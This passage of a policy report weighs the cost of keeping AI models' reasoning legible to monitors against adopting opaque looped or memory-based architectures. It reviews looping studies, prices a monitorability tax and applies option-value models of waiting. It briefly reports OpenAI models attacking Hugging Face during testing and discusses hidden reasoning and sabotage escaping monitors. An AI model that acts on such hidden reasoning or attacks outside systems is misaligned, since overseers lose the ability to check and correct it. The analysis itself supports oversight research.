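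*SMELT* (2026), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports the strongest result at equal training compute. The researchers ran the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model's layers twice. To offset the extra computation, they shortened the list of numbers that represents each token, then added experts to restore the number of parameters. The looped and ordinary models were within about 4% of each other in computation per token, total parameters and the memory needed for long texts. The researchers compared the two designs at four sizes, up to 54 billion parameters, and calculated how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. Looping saved 6.8–10.0% in training runs of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and 14.7–18.0% in runs ten times larger.

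Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopTitan*, argue that the loop contributes almost nothing to this gain. They rebuilt the recipe one change at a time and added the loop last. The model without the loop had the same 18 layers of calculation, but every layer had its own parameters and the middle layers had half as many experts. The full looped recipe improved prediction by about 0.6% over a standard 12-layer model, and the version without the loop improved it by 0.7%. Switching the standard model to a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts parameters during training, improved prediction by 2.4%.

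They also tried adding a second pass without shrinking the model, which took 31% more compute and improved prediction by about 1.2%. They estimated that spending the same compute on more training text would have gained at least as much. More training text would be the better choice for most developers, because it doesn't raise the cost of serving the model.

These results don't quite contradict each other, because all of Tian and colleagues' comparisons used fewer than 10²⁰ operations, the smallest budget for which *SMELT* reports a saving. The loop may start to help only in larger runs. The two groups' results for ordinary models also conflict. Models with 18 layers did worse than models with 12 in ByteDance's tests but better in Tian and colleagues', and nobody has explained why.

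Looping and extra layers both add hidden depth, so for legibility the source of the gain matters less than how much depth is useful. Tian and colleagues tried ordinary models with 12 to 36 layers and found that 18 worked best, and in *SMELT* two passes beat three or four at equal compute. The best-supported gains therefore come from designs only about one and a half times as deep as the usual ones. That is reassuring for overseers, but it may not last, since Chen and colleagues' fitted formula predicts that larger training budgets will favour more passes.

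Looping looks worse in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) found that looped dense models did worse than ordinary ones at equal compute. Looped mixture-of-experts models beat ordinary dense models but trailed ordinary mixture-of-experts models. To test whether the disadvantage would disappear with scale, Schwethelm and colleagues trained one pair of dense models with about 20 times their previous largest budget, and the looped model was still behind by about as much.

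Looped models might have an advantage when training text is scarce. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a looped model with 97 million parameters scored 76.2 on a grammar test after training on limited text, 5.4 points more than a 48-layer ordinary model with the same serving compute. But the ordinary models got worse as they got deeper, and the shallowest scored 75.2, so the looped model led the best legible design by only one point. Its lead over the 48-layer model also shrank to 3.7 points when the training data included more than text.

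Companies have started to sell looped models anyway. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.4 in November 2026, with about 750 billion parameters and 28 layers that run twice. Z.ai added the loop to an existing model through further training, because it found that models looped from the start still trail ordinary ones at equal compute. Le Fil IA's *Z AI lance GLM-5.4* (2026) reports Z.ai's test on a 30-billion-parameter model, in which the looped version used about 10% more training compute and scores rose from 19.2 to 30.4 on AIME, a maths competition, and from 47.6 to 56.3 on a set of hard science questions. These gains are much larger than the studies of text prediction would suggest. Z.ai also says that GLM-5.4 is as intelligent as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but Maier's *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (2026) points out that Z.ai published no benchmark scores for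 the model itself.

Three days earlier, Thinking Machines Lab had released Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times. The company says this lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). That saves money, but it may also leave a monitor with less to read.

### Training difficulties

Looped models are harder to train, and a fair comparison should include the cost of failed runs. Repeated passes can make a model's internal numbers grow out of control. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) reports that when models with about 100 million parameters looped six or nine times, their error jumped and never recovered. Models three or four times larger survived six loops but did slightly worse than with three. *LoopMTP* (2026) found a rival looped design so unstable that it reports the best of 12 training settings for each number of loops.

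Better methods could increase the capability given up by staying legible. *Parcae* (2026) describes a way to stop a looped model's internal values from exploding. Its looped models beat ordinary ones of the same size trained on the same data, and matched ordinary ones up to twice their size, but these comparisons did not hold compute equal. Schwethelm and colleagues found that adding parallel routes for information between passes raised their exponent from 0.46 to 0.65. Four passes would then be equivalent to about 2.5 separate blocks, up from 1.9. A common shortcut, training only through the last few passes, lowered the exponent to 0.38. A developer that decides to wait should repeat the comparison each year, because this year's estimate of c may soon be too low.

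### The price of a smaller model that thinks longer

Some legible designs are easier to monitor than others. The smaller, longer-thinking models that Guan and colleagues tested could be easier to monitor than larger models of equal capability, but they cost more to run. The developer can calculate this extra cost, or monitorability tax, from its own token counts and prices.

Suppose a large model costs $10 per million tokens and writes 4,000 tokens to solve a typical task, so each task costs 4 cents. A smaller model costs $4 per million tokens but needs 13,000 tokens to do equally well, so each task costs 5.2 cents. The tax is 5.2 ÷ 4 − 1 = 30% of serving cost. The tax would be zero if the smaller model needed only 10,000 tokens.

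The result is different for response time. If the large model writes 80 tokens a second and the small one 150, users wait 50 seconds for the large model and 87 seconds for the small one, or 73% longer. Some customers would mind the longer wait more than the price.

A developer that spends $1 billion a year on serving would pay an extra $300 million to use the smaller model for everything. If it used the smaller model only for agents that can do serious damage, and those agents accounted for a fifth of serving costs, the tax would fall to $60 million.

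Training the smaller model could add to this. Karthik, Liza and colleagues point out in *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pretraining, so teaching a small model to make up for its size with long reasoning may take far more compute than training a larger one. They suggest letting a larger model stop partway through its layers when the next token is easy, which leaves less room for hidden reasoning. In a first test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a moderate setting skipped 6.4% of the layers but lowered answer coherence from 8.9 to 7.5 out of 10. A more aggressive setting skipped 22.4% and made the answers nearly incoherent. They hope the tax could eventually be negative, since skipping layers saves money, but they have not yet shown that the model writes out more of its real reasoning.

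### From percentages to money and months

A saving in training compute is easy to convert into dollars. If the opaque design needs a fraction s less compute to reach the same capability, a developer that keeps its model's reasoning legible has to spend 1/(1 − s) times as much. If s is 18%, matching a $1 billion opaque training run costs about $220 million extra.

A developer that can't get more chips has to wait instead. Suppose its effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows by a factor of g each year. The delay in months is

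12 × ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln g.

The next table assumes that g is 4.

| Training compute the opaque design saves (s) | Extra cost of matching a $1 billion opaque run | Delay without extra chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | None |
| 7% | $75 million | 0.6 months |
| 18% | $220 million | 1.7 months |
| 50% | $1,000 million | 6 months |

The rows for 7% and 18% roughly cover the savings that *SMELT* measured. Z.ai's statement about GLM-5.4 would imply a much larger saving. If a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters took proportionally more compute than one with 750 billion, the saving would be 63–75% and the delay 8 to 12 months. Faster progress shortens the delay. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, an 18% saving would be worth one month instead of 1.7. But each month of delay would matter more, because models would improve more in that time.

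A delay also hurts users. Suppose a year's improvement in the developer's models is worth $6 billion a year to its users, beyond what they pay. Staying 1.7 months behind would then cost them about $850 million a year. If the developer counted harm to outsiders when it estimated the benefit of legibility, it should count this loss too, or it will overstate the net value of legibility.

The cost of extra compute and the loss to users from a delay are two measures of the same loss, so the developer shouldn't add them up. If it can avoid the delay by spending $220 million on more compute, staying legible costs $220 million. The loss to users counts only if the developer can't buy the compute or chooses not to.

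Serving costs are a separate item because the developer pays them for as long as people use the model. They can lower the cost of staying legible as well as raise it. An opaque design that saves $100 million in training but adds $150 million to the year's serving costs leaves the developer $50 million worse off, so the developer loses no money by rejecting it.

### What the largest developers have not published

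OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published comparisons of legible and opaque designs at the size of their leading models. The largest training run in *SMELT* used about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations, and *SMELT* says that predicting results at budgets such as 10²⁵ would require training runs that large. Even at 10²², just beyond its data, the estimated saving for two of its three model types was about 20%, with a plausible range from zero to roughly 50%.

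Companies' releases provide some indirect evidence. OpenAI reportedly used recurrent depth in Astra, and Z.ai and Thinking Machines have announced looped models, so all three probably saw some gain in their own tests. This makes it less likely that avoiding light looping gives up no capability. It is weak evidence about designs that remove the reasoning text altogether, which no leading developer is known to have released. The public evidence is also biased, because a company that finds a large gain has a commercial reason to keep the details secret.

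An outsider therefore has to use a wide range. The next table is for a developer that, if it used the opaque design, would spend $1 billion each on training and serving during a one-year wait.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute the opaque design saves | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Extra training cost of staying legible | $0 | $111 million | $1,000 million |
| Extra serving cost of staying legible | $0 | $0 | $300 million |
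| Price of staying legible for a year (c) | $0 | $111 million | $1,300 million |

The low column fits Tian and colleagues' results, and the middle column is within the range *SMELT* reports. The high column allows for what developers may have found privately, but no published comparison at equal compute supports it.

The developer's decision changes across this range. In step one, the developer compared the reversal cost with c/p, using a 20% chance of bad news. With the middle column's estimate, that threshold is $555 million, so the developer would still adopt light looping, which costs $280 million to reverse, and wait on internal memories, which cost $2,500 million to reverse. The developer would wait on both with the low estimate and adopt both with the high one.

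A large developer can narrow the range by training matched pairs of models at several sizes. Tian and colleagues recommend including a version with the same resources but no loop, testing with more than one optimiser, and tuning the ordinary model properly. This tuning is easy to neglect because the engineers running the comparison have often spent months improving the new design and little time on the old one.

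## Step four: calculate how much capability is worth giving up

Step three estimated c, the developer's gain from adopting the opaque design now instead of waiting. The developer now needs to compare c with c*, the largest gain worth giving up. If c is above c*, it should adopt now, and if c is below c*, it should wait. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo base the choice of public policy on a similar comparison, between the monitorability tax and the benefit to society. The model below was made for this report and uses invented numbers to show how the parts of the calculation fit together.

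### A model with two periods

Period one is the year in which the developer could wait, and period two is everything after it. Adopting now brings a gain of c in period one and a further G in period two. With probability p the design is unsafe, in which case using it in period two causes a loss of L, which is larger than G. For now, suppose the developer can't undo the change.

A developer that waits forgoes c and avoids the risk during period one. Before period two begins, it learns the truth about the design with probability q. Otherwise it learns nothing.

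Keeping the legible design has a value of zero throughout. The legible design also carries some hazard, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, counts the hazard that people face while they are still learning. Here, only the opaque design's extra hazard matters, and the developer should already have subtracted its expected size in period one from c. L in step one was also a net figure, so L − G replaces it here.

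Let G be 10, L be 100 and p be 8%. The expected loss is 8, so the opaque design is worth 10 − 8 = 2 on average in period two, and adopting now is worth c + 2 in total.

Now suppose the developer waits and has an even chance of learning whether the design is safe. If it learns nothing, adopting the design still has an average payoff of 2, so it adopts. If it does learn, there is a 92% chance that the design is safe and the developer adopts it for a payoff of 10, and an 8% chance that the design is unsafe and the developer keeps its legible design for a payoff of 0. The average of these is 9.2. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 9.2 = 5.6, and adopting now is better only if c is more than 3.6.

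In general, adopting now is worth

c + G − pL,

and waiting is worth

q(1 − p)G + (1 − q)(G − pL).

The two are equal when

c* = qp(L − G).

The product qp is the probability that the design is unsafe and the developer finds out in time, and L − G is what the developer saves by finding out. Nothing else differs between the two plans in period two, because the developer uses the design under both plans if it is safe or if nobody has noticed that it is unsafe.

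| Chance of learning the truth while waiting (q) | Most worth giving up (c*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 7.2 |

If waiting will bring no new information, the developer should give up no capability to wait, even with an 8% chance of permanently losing 100, because it would only take the same gamble a year later.

In this case c* equals the quasi-option value, which is the value of waiting when news is expected minus the value of waiting when none is (5.6 − 2 = 3.6). When q is 1, the formula is the same as in the two-state land example that Fisher and Hanemann used to argue against Freeman.

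### If the design looks bad on average

The formula changes if G is less than pL. Suppose p is 16%, so that the expected loss of 16 exceeds the gain of 10. A developer that waits and hears nothing will now stay legible, and will adopt the design only if it learns that the design is safe. Waiting is worth q(1 − p)G, and

c* = (pL − G) + q(1 − p)G.

With q at 0.5, this is 6 + 4.2 = 10.2. The 6 is what the developer would expect to lose by committing to a design worse than the one it has, and it would be included in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Only the 4.2 is quasi-option value. So when q falls to zero, c* now falls to 6, rather than to zero as it did before.

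Under Traeger's rule, adopting now is worthwhile only if its net present value, c + G − pL, exceeds the quasi-option value plus the simple option value. If the design looks good on average, the simple option value is G − pL, which cancels, so c only has to exceed the quasi-option value. If the design looks bad on average, the simple option value is zero because nobody would adopt later without news, so c must exceed the quasi-option value plus pL − G.

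At 8%, only bad news would change the developer's decision, while at 16% only good news would. Learning is worth most at 10%, where the design breaks even on average and the quasi-option value is 4.5.

### If the developer can go back

Now let the developer return to legible reasoning at a cost of R. It learns the truth after adopting, but before period two, with probability q′. If the design turns out to be unsafe, going back costs R, while staying costs L − G, so the developer goes back as long as R is no more than L − G. The ability to do so is worth q′p(L − G − R) to a developer that adopts now, and this amount comes off c*. For a design that looks good on average,

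c* = (q − q′)p(L − G) + q′pR.

If R is 20 and both q and q′ are 0.5, the first term is zero and the second is 0.5 × 0.08 × 20, so c* falls from 3.6 to 0.8. The option loses more than three-quarters of its value when it is possible to go back for a fifth of the possible loss.

Easy reversal doesn't help a developer that doesn't know it should reverse. If q′ were zero, c* would go back up to 3.6 even if R were zero. A developer may also learn more from using a design than from studying it, in which case q′ exceeds q and c* can be negative.

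The closest published calculation concerns AI adoption in general. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, has a planner choose how widely society should adopt AI in each of two periods. Adoption brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, a damage d in each period. If a laboratory finds any harm with probability λ, and adoption is irreversible, a planner who is inclined to adopt gains from adopting more in the first period only when

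b − μd > δλμ(d − b),

where δ discounts the second period. The right-hand side is qp(L − G) in different letters, apart from the discounting. With b at 10, d at 100, μ at 8%, λ at one half and almost no discounting, the left side is 2 and the right side is about 3.6, so the planner should hold back. If the planner can reverse adoption for nothing, Gans finds that laboratory learning gives no reason to delay, just as c* is zero here when R is zero and q equals q′.

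Other models give the decision-maker more choices. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) lets a firm pilot an AI system, which costs less than deploying it and lets the firm learn without committing. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that can adopt a risky technology gradually, and find that doing so is best when people can learn about the risks as they go. An all-or-nothing model therefore probably overstates how sharp the choice is.

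### Which guesses matter most

A developer can only guess at p and L, so it should check how much c* changes when those guesses change. The table keeps G at 10 and q at 0.5, and again assumes that the developer can't go back.

| Chance the design is unsafe (p) | L = 50 | L = 100 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 8% | 1.6 | 3.6 | 10.6 |
| 16% | 3.2 | 10.2 | 26.2 |

Doubling both p and L from the middle of the table multiplies c* by seven. The increase is this steep because c* rises faster once the expected loss passes 10. Below that level, a developer that waits and learns nothing will adopt anyway, so waiting avoids only about half of any extra expected loss. Above it, the developer won't adopt without good news, so waiting avoids all of the extra expected loss.

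The three cells on the diagonal from bottom left to top right all have an expected loss of 8, and their values are close together, at 3.2, 3.6 and 3.8. So a developer whose staff can't agree on p and L separately may still get a usable answer if they can agree on the product. This holds only for a developer that cares about averages. A developer that would go bankrupt from a loss of 200 has good reason to treat the top right cell differently.

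Increasing G alone lowers c* slightly, to 3.2 if G doubles, because the larger gain offsets more of the harm from an unsafe design. But a more capable design could also do more damage. If G and L both double, c* doubles to 7.2, and the developer should be willing to give up more to wait for the better model. Acemoglu and Lensman found something similar in their much richer model, that if damages are large and grow in proportion to a technology's productivity, faster growth calls for slower adoption.

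All this suggests working on L before refining the option calculation. A study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, described in OECD's *Quasi-option value*, gives some support for this. In that study, quasi-option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world.

### Two ways to get the wrong answer

Suppose c is 5. With the original numbers and q at 0.5, c* is 3.6, so the developer should adopt the design. The design could still be unsafe, but c* already accounts for that through L. Subtracting the expected loss of 8 from c would count the harm twice and wrongly favor waiting. Waiting doesn't avoid all of the loss, because half the time the developer will learn nothing and go on to take the same risk.

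B, the yearly value of legible reasoning from step two, is the extra harm the developer expects each year under the opaque design. The first year's B belongs in c, and the later years' B belongs in the expected loss, pL. An analyst can easily count the later years twice by estimating pL separately and then also subtracting several years of B.

Waiting is worth 5.6, and adding the quasi-option value of 3.6 to that would be the same error. OECD's *Quasi-option value* quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, who say that anyone who already plans in sequence has no reason to calculate quasi-option value. That seems right for making the decision, but the figure is useful for explaining to a board why a product with positive expected value should wait.

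The opposite mistake is to credit waiting with option value when no finding would change the decision. Suppose a year of research can't settle whether the design is safe but would refine the estimate of p from 8% to either 6.5% or 9.5%. The developer would adopt the design at either figure, since both are below 10%, so the research has no option value for this decision, even if it is excellent science.

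If the research could instead move the estimate to 2% or 14%, with equal chances, the developer would adopt at 2% and get 8 on average, and refuse at 14% and get 0. That averages to 4, compared with 2 without the research, so waiting for it is worth up to 2. Research can be worth waiting for without proving a design safe or unsafe, as long as it could move the estimate enough to change the developer's decision.

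A finding must also be able to change the decision in practice. If a company has already promised customers the opaque model for next spring and would ship it whatever its researchers found, its q is effectively zero, so it loses c by delaying and gains nothing.

### Estimating how safe is safe enough

The hardest number to estimate is p. No developer has a long record of using very deep opaque models, and outsiders often don't know what architecture a model uses. Redwood Research wants companies to publish externally verified information about how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning, which would at least let others make an informed guess at p.

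A developer can often avoid estimating p by calculating the break-even probability (the value of p at which c equals c*) and judging only whether the true probability is higher or lower.

The next table shows this calculation for the two designs from step one, using the invented costs from steps one to three. With each unit in the model set at $50 million, G is $500 million and L is $5 billion. For simplicity, the table uses the same G and L for both designs, although both values would probably be lower for light looping.

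| | Light looping | Internal memories |
|---|---|---|
| Price of staying legible for a year | $111 million | $111 million |
| Extra harm expected in that year | $6 million | $90 million |
| Gain from adopting now (c) | $105 million | $21 million |
| Reversal cost (R) | $280 million | $2,500 million |
| Break-even p if the developer always learns the truth | 38% | 0.8% |
| Break-even p if it learns the truth half the time | 13% | 1.7% |

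To justify adopting internal memories now, the developer would have to be more than 98% sure they were safe. A team could sensibly debate whether its evidence meets that demanding standard without agreeing on an exact probability. For light looping, being 90% sure is enough in both rows.

For light looping, the decision depends heavily on the chance of learning whether the design is unsafe. If that risk is 20%, the developer should adopt it under step one's assumption that it would always find out and could then easily go back. If it would find out only half the time, 20% is above the break-even point and it should wait. Internal memories are so hard to reverse that a lower chance of learning strengthens the case for adopting them, because it reduces the gain from waiting more than it reduces what the developer could recover after adopting.

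### When nobody can agree on the odds

A break-even figure doesn't settle the decision if it falls in the middle of the plausible range. Suppose experts' estimates of p range from 2% to 14%, with the original G and L, no way to reverse adoption, and q at 0.5. Then c* ranges from 0.9 to 8.3. A developer with a c of 0.5 should wait and one with a c of 10 should adopt, whichever expert is right. If c is between 0.9 and 8.3, the developer needs some way to handle the disagreement.

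The standard approach is to average the estimates. If the developer finds 2% and 14% equally believable, it should act as if p were 8%, for which c* is 3.6. Being unsure about the odds strengthens the case for waiting only if the developer expects to become less unsure.

Many people are uncomfortable with this, and would rather bet on known odds than on unknown odds with the same average. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. *Precautionary principle* (Gollier and Treich, 2020) lists it as one of three effects that may support precaution, alongside the irreversibility effect and a "precautionary effect". An ambiguity-averse developer might lean towards the top of the range and use, say, 12%, which raises c* to 6.4. People disagree about whether this is reasonable, but a developer that does it should say how far it is leaning, so that others can see how much more capability it is willing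 to give up as a result.

Minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, doesn't require the developer to estimate the probability that the design is safe. The developer calculates the largest regret each choice could lead to, then picks the choice for which that regret is smallest. Suppose a developer that waits is certain to learn the truth. If the design is safe, a developer that waited has a regret of c. If it is unsafe, a developer that adopted loses L − G but keeps c, so its regret is 90 − c. The developer should therefore adopt only if c is greater than 90 − c, or 45.

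The minimax regret threshold of 45 is more than six times the 7.2 that follows from an 8% chance. In this model, minimax regret gives the same answer as treating the odds as even, which is hard to defend if the developer has any evidence that its design is safe. The result also depends on which worst case the team includes. If a team member suggests a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold jumps from 45 to 495, however far-fetched the suggestion. The threshold falls to 10 if the developer is sure to discover the problem after adopting the design and can reverse the decision at a loss of 20. Minimax regret seems most useful for finding out which scenario is causing a disagreement.

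A regulator may know how likely a technology is to be harmful but not what the firm developing it will discover, or when. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this case, in which the firm may also care less about the harm than society does. The regulator wants the policy with the best worst-case result.

The answer is a cap on how far the firm can scale the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as news arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would go itself, using only what it knows. A firm that goes more slowly does so to keep the technology small in case of bad news, and in the model this never leaves society worse off. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst case. They also prove that, if the number of possible technology levels is finite, this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would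 never have a reason to abandon later. For opaque designs, such a cap might limit how much opaque serial depth could grow in a year. The regulator would still need an estimate of p to set it.

### Does scientific uncertainty justify precaution?

People who can't estimate p often appeal to the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version, written for the environment, is that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. One could go further and argue that society should hold back now because scientists will know much more in a few years. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows when that argument is correct.

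They imagine a person who consumes something that may be toxic. Any harm comes in the second period and is proportional to the amount that has built up by then. They compare two worlds with the same initial odds of harm, but in one of them scientists will learn more before the second period. They ask in which world the person should consume less now.

Better information improves the person's choice in the second period, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back today. But it also makes their future consumption more variable, because they will consume a lot after good news and little after bad news. That gives them more reason to hold back today if they respond to a riskier future by putting more aside, a tendency economists call prudence.

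Leaving irreversibility aside, Gollier and colleagues found that if the substance is either harmful or not, with nothing in between, the second effect wins only when prudence is more than twice risk aversion. If v is the person's utility from consumption, the condition is

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′).

For the most common kind of utility function, with constant relative risk aversion γ, the left side is (γ + 1)/x and the right side is 2γ/x, where x is consumption. The condition therefore holds exactly when γ is less than 1. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so they don't establish whether it holds.

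In their numerical example, a person with a γ of 0.5 cuts early consumption from 10 to 4 as the expected information improves. If the person also can't get rid of the substance faster than it decays naturally, early consumption falls below 2. At a γ of exactly 1, better information doesn't change early consumption unless this irreversibility constraint binds. At a γ of 2, better information raises early consumption when the constraint is absent and can raise or lower it when the constraint is present.

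The two-period model of adoption avoids this complication because its developer cares only about average outcomes and makes an all-or-nothing choice. That leaves only the irreversibility effect, which always favours waiting. The complication returns if the choice is how many loops to use or how many agents to move to an opaque design, if harm builds up with use, and if the possible losses are large enough for risk aversion to matter. A government deciding how much opaque AI to allow could face all three conditions. It could still justify restraint by the size of the expected harm or the difficulty of going back, but the prospect of better science would not justify it without some view about prudence and risk aversion.

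## Step five: adjust for how fast, and from what, overseers learn

Step four treated waiting as a single year that either settled the question or didn't. A real developer can wait as long as it likes, and the answer might come next month or in ten years. So it helps to replace q, the chance of learning the truth, with λ, the rate of learning. If λ is 0.5 a year, overseers take two years on average to find out whether an opaque design is safe to use. If λ is 2, they take six months on average.

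### A threshold for each year of waiting

Let the opaque design bring a gain of g a year. With probability p it is unsafe, in which case it also does harm of h a year. The discount rate is r, and for now the developer can't undo adoption, so any harm goes on for good. Adopting now is then worth

(g − ph)/r.

A developer that waits gets nothing until the truth arrives. The delay reduces the value of whatever comes afterwards by a factor of λ/(r + λ), which is 0.83 if λ is 0.5 and r is 0.1. With probability 1 − p the news is good, and the developer adopts the design and gains g/r. If the news is bad, it stays legible. Waiting is therefore worth

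λ/(r + λ) × (1 − p)g/r.

The two are equal when g is

g* = ph(r + λ)/(r + pλ),

and waiting is better as long as g is below this. The table takes p as 0.05, h as 100 and r as 0.1.

| Rate of learning (λ) | Average wait for the truth | Most worth giving up each year (g*) | Discounted total given up at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It never comes | 5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 24 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 months | 52.5 | 25 |

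The last column is g* divided by r + λ, or ph/(r + pλ). Faster learning justifies a larger yearly sacrifice, but the developer makes it for a shorter time, so the total falls. A board that expects an answer in about six months should accept roughly ten times the yearly sacrifice, and half the total, that it would accept if no answer were coming.

To see why, rearrange the condition for g* as

g − ph = λ × p(h − g)/r.

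The left side is the average loss from waiting a year. The right side is the yearly chance of discovering that the design is unsafe, multiplied by the permanent loss that the discovery prevents. This product has the same form as qp(L − G) in step four. With λ at 0.5 and g at 24, both sides are 19. However fast people learn, g* never rises above h, because a design whose gain exceeds its harm is worth using even if it is unsafe.

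A more impatient developer should give up less. Doubling r to 0.2 lowers the middle threshold from 24 to 15.6.

The threshold also falls if the developer can go back. If it learns just as fast after adopting, and going back costs less than the permanent loss, then R takes the place of that loss and

g* = p(h + λR).

With R at 100 and λ at 0.5, g* is only 7.5.

A developer can use the same model to decide what to spend on research. If g is 10 and adoption is irreversible, waiting is worth 79 when λ is 0.5 and 90 when λ is 2. Making the research four times as fast is therefore worth about 11, slightly more than a year's forgone gain.

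### What silence means

The analysis so far has allowed for both good and bad news, but in practice researchers may be able to establish only one of the two. People who attack a model to look for flaws can show that it is unsafe, but they can't prove that no flaws remain. A team trying to read latent reasoning can show that its method works, but will probably never announce that the task is impossible.

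The formula for g* holds in all these cases if p is the current probability that the design is unsafe. The cases differ in how p changes while nobody reports anything. The next table is for a developer that has a yearly gain of 10 and can't reverse adoption, with p starting at 5% and λ at 0.5.

| What research can show | p after two years without news | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
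| That the design is safe or that it is unsafe | 5% | Keep waiting |
| Only that it is unsafe | 1.9% | Adopt after about 2.1 years |
| Only that it is safe | 12.5% | Wait until someone shows it is safe |

If only bad news can come, each year without news multiplies the odds that the design is unsafe by 0.61. After two such years, g* has dropped from 24 to 10.4, and it soon falls below the developer's gain of 10. If only good news can come, each year without news multiplies the odds by 1.65, giving the developer more reason to hold back. A company that plans to "review the decision in two years" should work out beforehand whether hearing nothing would raise or lower the odds that the design is unsafe.

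### When only adoption brings the answer

All this assumes that people learn equally fast whether or not the developer adopts. Fisher and Hanemann called learning independent if information arrives without development, and dependent if development produces it. They credited Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad (1984) in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, with pointing out that Arrow and Fisher's conclusions do not apply to dependent learning.

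The two-period model shows how much difference this can make. Keep p at 8%, G at 10 and L at 100, and let going back cost 20. Suppose a developer that waits has a 50% chance of learning the truth, while one that adopts has an 80% chance. Then

c* = (0.5 − 0.8) × 0.08 × 90 + 0.8 × 0.08 × 20 = −0.88.

Waiting is worth 5.6, and adopting is worth 6.48 before counting any first-period gain. The developer should adopt the opaque design even if it is slightly worse than the legible one at first, because using it is a better way than waiting to find out whether to keep it.

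But a developer can usually use the design without putting it into products. Suppose it could learn just as much from a contained trial, with no customers, while its products stayed legible. This option would be worth 7.76 minus the trial's cost, which is up to 2.16 more than waiting. It is also better than adopting at once unless c is more than 1.28 minus the trial's cost. The 1.28 is the expected cost of going back, which the developer avoids because its products never changed.

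The cost of a trial has to include any harm the experimental model might do. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, so developers can't assume a trial is contained just because they intended it to be.

A tiny trial is enough if even the smallest amount of development would reveal everything, which Fisher and Hanemann noted was Freeman's assumption. If information comes more gradually, the best amount of development depends on how quickly further development stops adding to what people know. An experiment with a few agents might show whether a probe can detect sabotage in a deeply looped model. It would reveal much less about a danger that appears only when thousands of agents from different companies exchange memories, which is also the case where going back would be hardest.

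Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning, like the botanists' study of the valley, was the more relevant case for most development decisions. In the published version of their paper, they called the finding that quasi-option value is positive "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning. The case of opaque AI is more mixed, because researchers can learn a lot from small models, but somebody may have to train one of the largest opaque models to find out whether a monitor works on it. The need for that test is a reason to train such a model, but it isn't a reason to sell it.

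A developer that already uses an opaque design can also learn by partly withdrawing it. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (2014) argues that even people who doubt that humans cause global warming have a reason to cut emissions, because a large change in either direction would help reveal the cause and a cut is easier to reverse than an increase. Similarly, a developer with a looped model could train a version with fewer loops, send it some of the traffic and see whether monitors catch more. If they don't, the developer can return to the original model.

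### Two models of AI adoption

Economists who model AI adoption disagree about its speed largely because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors that can each switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, whether or not anyone has adopted the technology. Some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so it is best for sectors to adopt gradually, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

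In Acemoglu and Lensman's worked example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't go back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen only from 20% to about 8%. They add that any chance of very large damage calls for a longer delay, even if the expected damage is small.

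Gans traces this advice to the assumption that people can learn without adopting AI, which he calls lab learning. He compares it with learning by doing, where the chance of noticing harm equals the share of society that has adopted AI. The next table gives the best level of adoption in the first period of his model, using step four's numbers, a benefit of 10 and possible damage of 100.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Can society go back? | Nobody learns anything | Lab learning | Learning by doing |
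|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | No | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| 10.5% | No | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| 16% | Yes, at no cost | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the top row, a planner who can learn only by doing stops at 64% adoption. Wider adoption makes harm easier to notice, but it also leaves society stuck with more of it. In the middle row, AI looks slightly bad on average, yet the planner adopts it for nearly half of society, because if no harm appears, the chance that AI is harmful drops to about 6% and full adoption becomes worthwhile. In the bottom row, the planner expects to lose 6 in the first period and gain 8.4 in the second, because AI has an 84% chance of being safe and bringing a further 10.

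The two papers disagree less than their advice suggests. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help people learn, and say this could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans accepts that laboratories may be the cheapest way to learn, although they can miss effects that depend on how people respond once a technology is widespread.

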